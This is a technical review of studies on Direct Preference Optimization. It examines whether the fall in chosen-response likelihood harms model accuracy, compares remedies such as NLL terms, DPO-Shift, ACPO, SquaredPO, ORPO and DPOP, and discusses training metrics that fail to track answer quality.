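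Pang and colleagues report that under plain DPO, the chosen log-probability clearly fell on GSM8K but barely rose on ARC-Challenge and MATH. Accuracy on GSM8K still improved over the starting model. It went up by five points on ARC-Challenge and stayed the same on MATH. Three tasks are too few to estimate a relationship, but these results don't fit a simple rule that accuracy suffers when the chosen likelihood falls and improves when it doesn't.

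### What the NLL term added

The GSM8K comparison is the strongest evidence in reasoning tasks that preventing the fall in chosen likelihood helps. Both models were trained on the same pairs from the same starting model, and the 11-point gap is far too large to be sampling noise. It is unclear whether accuracy improved because the chosen likelihood stayed high or because the NLL term is also a form of SFT.

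Imitation could explain much of the gain from the combined loss. On GSM8K, SFT alone added 9.6 points to the starting model, plain DPO added 6.2, and the combined loss added 17.5, slightly more than the two gains together. On MATH, where plain DPO added nothing, the combined loss was less than a point better than SFT alone. On ARC-Challenge, it was two points better than plain DPO, the better of its two parts on that task, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,172 test questions.

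Training on correct solutions before DPO didn't have the same effect as training on them during DPO. The model that went through SFT and then plain DPO reached only 60.3% on GSM8K. When Pang and colleagues kept the NLL term during the second stage, the model reached 73.1%, with or without SFT beforehand. Plain DPO seems to have undone some of what the model had learned from correct solutions, and the NLL term prevented this. This explanation is more specific than the claim that a lower likelihood is harmful, and it fits the evidence better.

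A high chosen likelihood was not enough by itself either. SFT on correct solutions also made wrong solutions more likely, so the model gave both similar log-probabilities. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, which may be why it did better than SFT on GSM8K.

Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, each time sampling new solutions from the latest model and using it as the reference. GSM8K accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Training once on twice as many pairs gave only 74.8%, so fresh samples from the improved model seem to have mattered. Each round had a new reference model and new chosen solutions, so these later gains don't show how a single long run would affect the likelihood of a fixed set of responses.

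The authors say it is unclear whether the NLL term is needed when the solutions come from other models. Their chosen and rejected solutions came mostly from the model being trained, so both started with a reasonably high probability. They also say it is unclear how well the method would work on general instructions with no clear best answer.

### Correcting only the mistakes

A preference pair may consist of a wrong solution and a version with a small correction. Such pairs are hard for DPO because the earlier analysis of gradient entanglement predicts that training can lower the probability of the shared text after the correction in the chosen response.

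In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) trained on pairs of this kind. They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the mistakes while keeping the original wording where possible. They discarded any pair in which more than 60% of the corrected solution fell outside its longest common subsequence with the original, which left about 4,000 pairs. The two solutions in a remaining pair could still differ in more than half of their text.

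Under DPO, the implicit reward of the corrected solutions stopped growing late in training, while that of the wrong solutions dropped sharply. Lin and Han conclude that DPO widened the margin mainly by suppressing wrong solutions. They link this to earlier reports of the same tendency, including *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024), which proposes a modified loss called DPO-Positive. But the stalled reward they observed doesn't establish that the corrected solutions became less likely than they were before training.

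Lin and Han compared DPO with losses that treat each response separately. The simplest, binary cross-entropy (BCE), rewards a positive implicit reward for the chosen response and a negative one for the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)) + \log \sigma(-\hat r(x,y_l))\big]$$

Unlike the DPO loss, this loss differs between the two policies described at the start. Policy A, with implicit rewards of +1 and −1, has a BCE loss of 0.627. Policy B, with rewards of −1 and −3, has a higher loss of 1.362 because its chosen response has become less likely.

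A second version, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), subtracts a running average $\delta$ of all chosen and rejected rewards before applying the same formula. Lin and Han also tried two losses that use only the corrected solutions, ordinary SFT and Reward-SFT. Reward-SFT keeps only the first term of the BCE loss, so it raises the corrected solution's likelihood less strongly as that likelihood climbs above its value under the reference model.

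| Training | Mathematics, mean of six tests (%) | Connect4 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

The Connect4 test measures whether a model can find winning moves in a board game that was not used in training, and IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions.

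DPO left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged, while BCE raised it by nearly five points. On Connect4, DPO nearly tripled accuracy, slightly more than BCE did. The mathematics result seems to be good evidence for Lin and Han's view that reasoning needs a loss that directly raises the likelihood of correct solutions. But such a large gain on Connect4, which also has exact answers, would be surprising if a stalled chosen reward had damaged reasoning in general.

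Reward-SFT raised the likelihood of corrected solutions, yet mathematics accuracy fell below its starting level, which is further evidence against the view that chosen likelihood is what matters. Lin and Han attribute the drop to the likelihood of wrong solutions, which rose too, because the two solutions in a pair share so much text. This matches what Pang and colleagues saw with SFT. Raising the likelihood of both solutions does little to stop the model from taking the wrong step where they differ.

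### Does BCO prevent the fall?

BCO gave the best mathematics accuracy, but its loss doesn't penalise an equal fall in the implicit rewards of all responses. If every implicit reward drops by 2, the average $\delta$ also drops by 2, and the loss doesn't change. If every pair in the dataset were like the one in the earlier example, policies A and B would both have a BCO loss of 0.627. In practice, BCO led to higher rewards for the corrected solutions than BCE did, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

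So the advantage over DPO may have a different source. The weight DPO gives a pair shrinks quickly as the margin grows, falling to about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. If the chosen and rejected rewards are +5 and −5, which is the same margin, BCE gives each response a weight of about 0.0067, nearly 150 times as much. BCO gives the same weight if $\delta$ is zero. DPO may have stopped learning from these pairs earlier. Lin and Han report that its loss converged rapidly, which fits this explanation.

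They trained with $\beta = 0.1$ throughout. A smaller $\beta$ would have let DPO keep learning longer, because the same change in log-probability would have produced a smaller margin. If DPO then caught up with BCE while the chosen reward stayed flat, early saturation would be the better explanation. If DPO instead kept suppressing wrong solutions without improving at mathematics, Lin and Han's account would look stronger.

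### Larger margins and worse logic

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps at each of 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. The study shows why a larger margin is a poor substitute for a test of reasoning. It measures the margin and not the chosen likelihood, so it can't show whether a fall in chosen likelihood is harmful.

Pollanen scored logic with three fixed questions, two syllogisms and one about ordering. The score is the per-token log-probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, averaged over the questions, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answers. For LLaMA-2-7B, runs with a larger DPO margin tended to have a lower logic score, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs. For Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27.

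The first figure is a correlation, so it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how much the score changes. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2-7B's logic as "frozen" across the sweep, and the model's score was already well below zero (−0.95) when $\beta$ was 0.01. The runs therefore don't show a model that reasoned well until DPO gave it a large margin.

Margins are also hard to compare across values of $\beta$ because $\beta$ is part of the margin. For Mistral-7B, the final margin was 1.4 at the smallest $\beta$ and 8.3 at the largest. If Pollanen's margin follows the usual definition, dividing by $\beta$ gives the change in the log-probability gap between the two responses. That change is about 2,800 nats at the smallest $\beta$ and 83 at the largest, so the run with the smaller margin pushed the responses much further apart.

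Three questions are also too few to measure reasoning ability. At $\beta = 0.01$, Mistral-7B's average logic score was +0.04, but the individual scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. Some runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds had average scores of opposite sign. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was highest at $\beta = 0.02$, where the average logic score was −0.02. A score so close to zero hardly supports Pollanen's description of this result as a benchmark gain that masks strongly negative logic.

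### Reasoning models that improved under DPO

In *InfiAlign*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2025) used DPO as a short final stage for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, one first trained with SFT on 92,000 examples and the other on 165,000. For DPO, they used about 10,000 pairs of responses to mathematics, code and science problems. The chosen responses were solutions by much stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected ones were the SFT model's own wrong answers.

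The gains were mostly in mathematics. The table gives the change from the SFT model to the DPO model in percentage points:

| Test | Smaller SFT set | Larger SFT set |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | +4.6 | −2.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +0.7 | +5.3 |
| MATH500 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | −3.6 | −2.7 |
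| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Mean of all six | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The average improvement over both AIME years is 2.6 points for one model and 1.4 for the other, both less than the 3.89% claimed in InfiAlign's abstract. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so a gain of five points means fewer than two more problems solved. Both models also got worse on MMLU-Pro. InfiAlign shows that DPO can improve scores in competition mathematics after SFT, but gives little evidence that DPO improved reasoning overall.

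Cai and colleagues don't report the chosen likelihood, so the improvement in mathematics can't be counted as a case of a harmless fall. The likelihood could have risen or fallen. The chosen solutions came from other models, which may have left room for them to become more likely. But the SFT data also included many solutions by strong reasoning models, so the model had already learned to imitate similar text.

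In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) found broader gains in models that use a tool to reason. These models translate a problem into a formal language and send it to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. The model reads the result, corrects its translation if necessary and eventually answers.

To generate training data, a larger model attempted each problem several times. Ganguly and colleagues accepted an attempt if it reached the right answer and made meaningful use of Z3. They used SFT to train Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the accepted attempts, then applied DPO with accepted attempts as the chosen responses. The rejected responses included failed attempts and some that reached the right answer with weak support from Z3.

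They tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem:

| Model size | Accuracy before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| 9 billion | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| 27 billion | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 |

DPO improved all three models, although most of the gain for the two smaller ones came from SFT. The share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% before training to 89.2% after SFT and 91.7% after DPO. DPO also shortened the model's attempts from an average of about 13,700 tokens to 12,700, so the improvement didn't depend on longer answers.

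Ganguly and colleagues ran SFT until its loss levelled off, then ran DPO with the same kind of accepted attempts as chosen responses. This comes close to the premise of *From r to Q*. If SFT had fitted those attempts well, DPO should have made them less likely, even as accuracy rose, so the experiment would be a good test of whether a predicted fall can be harmless in reasoning. Ganguly and colleagues, however, state that DPO raises the probability of accepted attempts, which is the usual reading of the gradient. Their main results cover accuracy, consistency and the use of Z3, but don't include the measurements of chosen likelihood needed to confirm either prediction.

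Further SFT did almost as well as DPO. On five hard benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 58.5% after SFT and 60.3% after DPO. When Ganguly and colleagues spent the same amount of computation on further SFT instead, accuracy reached 59.1%. The model then solved 44.0% of the problems on all four attempts, compared with 43.9% after DPO. Reliability was therefore nearly the same, even though further SFT directly raises the likelihood of accepted attempts and DPO doesn't necessarily do so.

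The contrast with GSM8K is hard to explain by likelihood alone. Both studies first trained models to imitate successful solutions, then used plain DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful ones. Accuracy dropped by about five points in Pang and colleagues' run and rose slightly in all three of Ganguly and colleagues' models. The studies differ in their models, their learning rates and the source of their solutions. Z3 also gives a model a chance to find and fix a faulty step before answering, which the GSM8K model didn't have. A small loss of probability on the right next token may therefore reduce accuracy less in tool use than in a solution the model must get right in one pass.

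## Experiments that prevent the fall and compare the results

If the fall in chosen likelihood makes answers worse, a loss that prevents the fall should produce better answers. Researchers can test this by training two models from the same starting point on the same pairs, changing only the loss. This is a stronger test than comparing checkpoints of ordinary DPO runs, but no loss changes only the chosen likelihood. Pang and colleagues' NLL term, for example, also trained the model to imitate correct solutions. Most other remedies add imitation too, though this is harder to see from their formulas.

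On chat benchmarks so far, models trained with these remedies score about the same as models trained with DPO for one epoch. The remedies help most clearly when training goes on too long, and in that case they may work only by keeping the model close to where it started.

### What the remedies add to a training step

A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $w(g_w - g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $w = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is a weight that shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. An NLL term adds a multiple of $g_w$, the direction of ordinary SFT on the chosen response.

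DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor $f$ below one. The direction becomes

$$w(g_w - f g_l) = w\big[f(g_w - g_l) + (1-f)\,g_w\big]$$

This is a weaker DPO step plus some SFT on the chosen response. DPO-Positive (DPOP) also adds a multiple of $g_w$. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives its loss as the DPO loss with a penalty that applies only while the chosen response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. While it applies, the penalty adds $\lambda g_w$ to the bracket in the DPO step, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. If any of these methods improves a model, the improvement could come from the added SFT.

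The earlier example of gradient entanglement shows what this does to both responses. The squared gradient lengths were 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, with an inner product of 5. The table gives the change in each log-probability for a small step, in units of $w$ times the step size:

| Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
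| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| DPO plus $0.25w$ of imitation | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| DPO plus $w$ of imitation | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Both methods can stop the chosen response's likelihood from falling, but they also slow the growth of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Applying either method more strongly also makes the rejected response more likely, because the two responses are so similar. If a model then performs worse, the smaller gap could be the cause, even if the higher chosen likelihood helped in itself.

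The NLL term also changes how long the model keeps learning, because its weight stays constant while DPO's shrinks. Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and an NLL weight of 1, the NLL term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the gradient that raises the chosen response's likelihood. They warn that the NLL term can dominate training and move the policy far from the reference model.

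Their calculation applies to an NLL term summed over the whole response. Pang and colleagues used the same two settings but divided their NLL term by the number of tokens. For a 200-token solution, the NLL term had a weight of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training. DPO's weight falls to 0.005 only when the margin reaches about 2.9. Two experiments that both add "an NLL term with weight 1" can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they train the model to imitate the chosen responses.

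### Varying the weight of the NLL term

Experiments with several NLL weights can show whether a larger weight gives better results, although a single experiment can't separate the effect of a higher likelihood from the effect of imitating the chosen responses. Shi and colleagues trained their 7B model on UltraFeedback with three values of $\beta$ and, for each, four weights on the NLL term.

The NLL term made little difference to win probability where it barely changed the chosen likelihood, as nearly any theory would predict. Where it did raise the likelihood, win probability didn't reliably improve and could get worse. They found a similar pattern with the 35B model on their private dataset, and concluded that the NLL term can regulate likelihood but doesn't protect a model from over-optimisation.

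The runs with a raised likelihood suggest that a higher chosen likelihood isn't always better, but they don't show that the original fall was harmless. The larger NLL weights may have raised the likelihood past its best level, or narrowed the gap between chosen and rejected responses, as in the table above.

### DPO-Shift and the cost in margin

DPO-Shift provides a finer test because its factor $f$ can take any value between no remedy ($f = 1$) and a strong one. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with a DPO step, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$ and the margin by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$. They measured both quantities for a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback test pairs, before any preference training. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative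 for 81.7%, so the method usually raises the chosen likelihood and reduces the margin relative to DPO.

They then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on UltraFeedback with ten fixed values of $f$ and scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are some of the scores out of 10:

| $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
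| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The strongest remedy gave the highest chosen likelihood and the lowest scores. The milder $f$ values of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 beat DPO for Llama, but none of the ten fixed values did for Qwen. Yang and colleagues also tried six schedules that changed $f$ during training. Of all 16 settings, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen.

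These gains are probably too small to rely on. Llama's score drops by 0.29 between $f = 0.9$ and $f = 0.95$, although the two losses are nearly the same, and this drop is larger than the best setting's 0.22 lead over DPO. The scores have no error bars. Comparing the best of 16 settings with a single DPO score also favours the remedy, since some of the 16 will do well by luck.

The study's most useful comparison is at $f = 0.95$. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out chosen responses. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. Perplexity was 4.5 for DPO-Shift and 19.0 for DPO, a difference of about 1.45 nats per token, which makes a typical token in a chosen response four times less likely under DPO. Despite this large difference, DPO-Shift scored no better than DPO on MT-Bench for either model, though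 MT-Bench is a small chat benchmark with a noisy judge.

Yang and colleagues present the perplexity on chosen responses as a sign that DPO-Shift may be the better method. But this perplexity is another measure of the chosen likelihood, so it shows that DPO-Shift had its intended effect on that likelihood without showing that the answers improved.

Their win-rate experiment has a related problem. The researchers gave the judge, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, the dataset's reference answer and instructed it to consider both general quality and closeness to that answer. DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but such a judge will tend to favour whichever model stays closer to the chosen responses. The researchers also noticed that DPO's answers were generally longer and less meaningful. That difference would be a real advantage for DPO-Shift, but the win rate doesn't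 separate it from the credit given for resembling the reference answer.

Another experiment made the fall worse by setting $f = 1.05$, and Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. With this setting, if both log-probabilities fall by $D$ nats, the quantity that training maximizes rises by $0.05\beta D$, so the policy can keep lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. The same shared fall would not change the ordinary DPO loss. The failure at 1.05 shows that a fall can destroy a model when the loss rewards it directly, which differs from a fall that arises as a side effect.

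### Claimed benefits for models that handle images

*ACPO* makes a stronger case for the remedy in models that answer questions about images. It argues that the chosen and rejected responses often share words that correctly describe the picture. If DPO makes those words less likely, the model may rely on what usually appears in text and describe objects that aren't there.

The method also scales down the implicit reward of the rejected response, but it calculates the factor afresh from the current rewards and the lengths of the two responses:

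$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat r(x,y_w) - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{\hat r(x,y_l)}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\delta$ sets a target that grows with the length of the responses. The experiments used about 320,000 private preference pairs and InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had gone through SFT but no preference training. ACPO reversed the decline in chosen reward seen under DPO. In the reported results, it generally outperformed DPO, DPO-Shift and four other baselines, including the model before preference training, on tests of hallucination such as HallusionBench and on general tests such as MMBench. Every trained baseline used the same data and had its settings tuned separately, which makes the comparison fairer than if only ACPO had been tuned.

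The paper attributes the improvement to training pushing less against rejected responses once the margin reaches its target. That can't be the whole explanation for long responses. With $\delta = 0.1$, the paper's illustrative value, the target for two 200-token responses is 40, and DPO's weight on a pair is nearly zero long before its margin gets that high. For two 10-token responses the target is only 2, which training can easily reach.

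The formula also makes ACPO partly imitation training, which may matter more. When the rejected response is more likely than under the reference model and the chosen reward is below the target, $\hat\alpha$ is zero, so the step doesn't use the rejected response and only trains the model to imitate the chosen one. Many of the chosen captions in ACPO's dataset came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Better results on hallucination tests could therefore come from learning those captions, from protecting shared words, or from both.

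### SquaredPO and long training runs

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* instead changes how the underlying objective measures distance from the reference model. Let $t$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log t$, and the paper's method, SquaredPO, replaces it with $\beta (\log t)/t$. Dividing by $t$ makes little difference while a response is about as likely as under the reference model, but it makes the reward drop steeply once the response becomes much less likely.

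The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR summaries with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the starting model. They also tested χPO, an earlier loss that the paper's theory predicts will displace probability less than DPO but more than SquaredPO.

| Epochs of training | Win rate, SquaredPO (%) | Win rate, χPO (%) | Win rate, DPO (%) |
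|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

DPO did slightly better than SquaredPO after one epoch, within the margin of error, and then got much worse. The chosen likelihood fell under both losses in the first epoch, but it fell less under SquaredPO, which also avoided DPO's most extreme falls, and this difference grew with further training. After two and four epochs, the three methods ranked by win rate in the same order as their predicted resistance to displacement. This is the clearest case in which a remedy for the fall also prevented a decline in answer quality.

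However, SquaredPO never did much better than the starting model. Its win rate was within about a point of 50% after every stage, which one would also expect if the policy had barely changed.

SquaredPO's loss does hold the policy close to the reference model. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$. If the chosen response keeps its probability and the rejected one loses 5 nats, SquaredPO reaches a margin of about 7.4, and the pair has almost no further influence on training. DPO needs a gap of about 740 nats to reach the same margin. SquaredPO also gives no reward for raising a response's log-probability by more than 1 nat, because $(\log t)/t$ peaks there. So the experiment compares SquaredPO with a loss that can keep changing the policy for much longer.

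DPO with a larger $\beta$ or a lower learning rate would also have changed the policy less. If that prevented the decline just as well, keeping the policy close to its starting point would be enough to explain the result, and the chosen likelihood would have no special role. The researchers used standard DPO settings for all three losses and didn't tune SquaredPO, so the comparison at one epoch may understate how well SquaredPO can perform.

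After one epoch, models trained with the two losses scored almost the same on broader benchmarks. SquaredPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2%, compared with 29.6% for DPO, and their MT-Bench scores were 7.924 and 7.925, respectively. Within MT-Bench, SquaredPO did slightly better on coding and worse on science and engineering questions, with little difference elsewhere. These results come from the stage of training before DPO's win rate on summaries collapsed. They suggest that the smaller fall in likelihood brought no general benefit in a short run.

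### Twenty losses with the same data and code

Researchers who propose a new loss have an interest in showing that it beats DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, partly avoids this problem by running many losses in one codebase. Li trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, using preference pairs built from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems, with five random seeds per loss.

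None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. Because 19 comparisons give chance many opportunities to produce a winner, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19, which gives 0.0026. These are the results for DPO, for three losses that work to keep the chosen likelihood up, and for SimPO, which came last:

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO (points) | $p$-value |
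|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.76 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

ORPO combines SFT on the chosen response with a preference term and uses no reference model. It ranked first out of the 20, with DPOP second and Cal-DPO fifth. Li concludes from the overall result that the choice of loss hardly matters, but these data don't support so strong a conclusion.

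With only five runs per loss, the study could miss large effects. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but at the corrected threshold the chance is below 5%. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations, or roughly 8 points given the spread of the DPO runs. Without the correction, the reported figures give 95% confidence intervals of about 1 to 7 points for the gains from both ORPO and DPOP, so either gain could be large enough to matter.

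A plan made in advance to test only ORPO and DPOP could have used a threshold of 0.025, and both would have passed. But choosing those two after seeing the ranking would defeat the purpose of the correction. A fair set of methods to test would include at least Cal-DPO as well, which doesn't pass even the uncorrected threshold.

If the gains are real, imitation could explain them. In Li's separate comparison of the main methods at the same model size, SFT on GSM8K's own solutions reached 54.4%, against 49.1% for DPO. ORPO and DPOP both scored just below SFT. Li never measured the chosen likelihood, so we can't tell from the study whether it fell under DPO or whether ORPO and DPOP prevented a fall.

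### Problems with the seeds and the definitions

A software bug makes Li's $p$-values harder to trust. The training code didn't pass the random seed to the component that orders the data, so runs of the same loss with different seeds could produce identical models. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO's accuracy at 1.5B dropped from 51.2% in the original run to an average of 49.1%, so the order of the data alone can shift a result by about two percentage points.

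The retrained methods didn't include ORPO or DPOP. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 losses finished with exactly the same loss value on all five seeds, and attributes this to the bug. Yet the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was at least 0.6 points for all 20. These two results are hard to reconcile, because identical models should have identical accuracy when they always generate the most probable next token, as they did in this evaluation. If some of the five runs were copies, there were fewer independent runs than the statistical tests assumed.

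It is also unclear how closely each loss matches its original definition. Li describes DPOP as "Prefweighted optimization" and groups it with methods that change weighting or calibration. That is a strange description of a penalty that applies when the chosen response becomes less likely, though the code might still implement the right formula. Cal-DPO's training loss ended between 10 and 45, which Li calls pathological, so its score may be a poor guide to how a well-tuned version would perform.

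SimPO shows how much the settings and the scoring can matter. It compares the two responses' average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and sets a target for the gap between them. With Li's settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a target of 0.5), the chosen response would need an advantage of 5 nats per token to reach the target, so its tokens would have to be, on average, about 150 times as likely as those in the rejected response. The loss would keep pushing to widen the gap throughout training.

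SimPO was the worst of the main preference methods at 1.5B but the best at 7B, where it scored 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. This lead depends on a strict rule about the answer's format. When Li used a more flexible rule to find the answer in the text, SimPO dropped to 81.0%, behind DPO (85.0%) and two other methods. SimPO has no term that keeps the chosen response likely, so its results at 1.5B and 7B don't test whether preventing a fall in that likelihood helps.

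If the gains from ORPO and DPOP come from imitation, they may disappear in larger models. SFT, which trains a model by imitation, was much better than DPO at 1.5B, but at 7B it added only 0.6 points to the starting model, while DPO added 8. Li didn't train ORPO or DPOP at 7B.

### What a cleaner test would need

The studies differ in how directly they test the effect of chosen likelihood:

| Remedy | Effect on chosen likelihood | Effect on the outcome | Strength of design |
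|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term (Shi and colleagues) | Raised it in some settings | Little change where likelihood barely moved; sometimes worse where it rose | Moderate: varies the dose, but adds imitation |
| DPO-Shift (Yang and colleagues) | Much higher than under DPO at $f = 0.95$ | No MT-Bench gain at that setting; lower scores at $f = 0.5$ | Moderate: fine range of doses, but noisy scores and a judge that rewards resemblance |
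| *ACPO* | Reversed the decline in chosen reward | Claimed gains on hallucination and general tests | Limited: tuned baselines, but private data and added imitation |
| SquaredPO | Smaller fall than under DPO | About level after one epoch; prevented a later decline | Moderate: clear effect over time, but also limits movement from the reference model |
| ORPO and DPOP (Li) | Not measured | About 4 points higher on GSM8K, not significant after correction | Weak: shared code and data, but few runs and a seed bug |

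A better experiment would control for the side effects. To test the effect of imitation, researchers could compare an NLL term on the chosen responses with an equally strong one on good responses to other prompts. Both terms would train the model to imitate good answers, but only the first would directly counteract the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood. If both models improved equally, directly counteracting the fall would have added no benefit.

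Researchers could test for distance by tuning DPO and the remedy separately, then comparing models at the same KL divergence from the reference model, with similar margins and answer lengths. An exact match may be impossible because changing the likelihood of one response affects the others. An approximate match would still show whether SquaredPO does better than a DPO run that stops sooner.

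## Measurements that separate harmless falls from harmful ones

A fall in chosen likelihood can accompany better or worse answers, so developers need another measurement to tell whether it is harmful. The most reliable check is to sample answers from the model and score them. That takes time and money, so researchers have also looked for cheaper warning signs in the training metrics and the model's token probabilities.

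### What the standard metrics miss

DPO code usually reports the loss on held-out pairs, the margin, and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. All three can improve while the answers get worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows DPO training curves in which the win rate was better when the held-out loss was higher, so a developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have kept a worse model.

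Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found a similar split when they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and measured its win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers. Early in the run, the win rate rose together with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling, but the win rate declined.

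Ranking accuracy is much harder to raise than preference accuracy. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability is 50 nats higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, perhaps because the chosen response is longer. The pair counts as correct for preference accuracy once its loss drops below 0.693. It counts as correct for ranking accuracy only when the chosen response becomes the likelier of the two, which requires a loss below $\log(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.007. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. A high preference accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model is more likely to generate the chosen response than the rejected one.

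The margin can be more useful when it is measured on new pairs. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) generated pairs from the current model throughout training and kept the checkpoint with the largest margin. After that point, the model's chosen and rejected responses became nearly indistinguishable, which showed that its answers had lost their variety. A margin measured on a fixed dataset can't detect this loss, because the responses never change.

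### The ten likeliest tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that need only the model's probabilities for its ten likeliest next tokens. One is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits if all ten are equally likely. A footnote in the paper gives the maximum as 1, which would be right for base-10 logarithms, but the choice of base doesn't affect whether the entropy rises or falls. The other warning sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability.

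In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy rose and then fell, often changing direction at about the same time as the win probability. In the hinge-loss runs, the entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' total probability fell.

The table shows both patterns with invented numbers for one position in a chosen response. The entropy column uses the ten probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Stage | Token in the chosen response | Main rival | Each of eight others | All ten together | Entropy (bits) |
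|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 12% | 1% | 100% | 1.16 |
| Reversal, midway | 45% | 45% | 1.25% | 100% | 1.67 |
| Reversal, late | 5% | 87% | 1% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Flattening, late | 30% | 10% | 2.5% | 60% | 2.46 |

In the reversal pattern, the chosen token loses probability throughout while another token gains it. Entropy rises as their probabilities converge, then falls once the other token dominates. The chosen likelihood alone would show a steady decline but not when the other token became more likely.

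In the flattening pattern, the chosen token is still the most likely, but tokens outside the top ten now hold 40% of the probability. A model that samples from the full distribution would pick one of them 40% of the time. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

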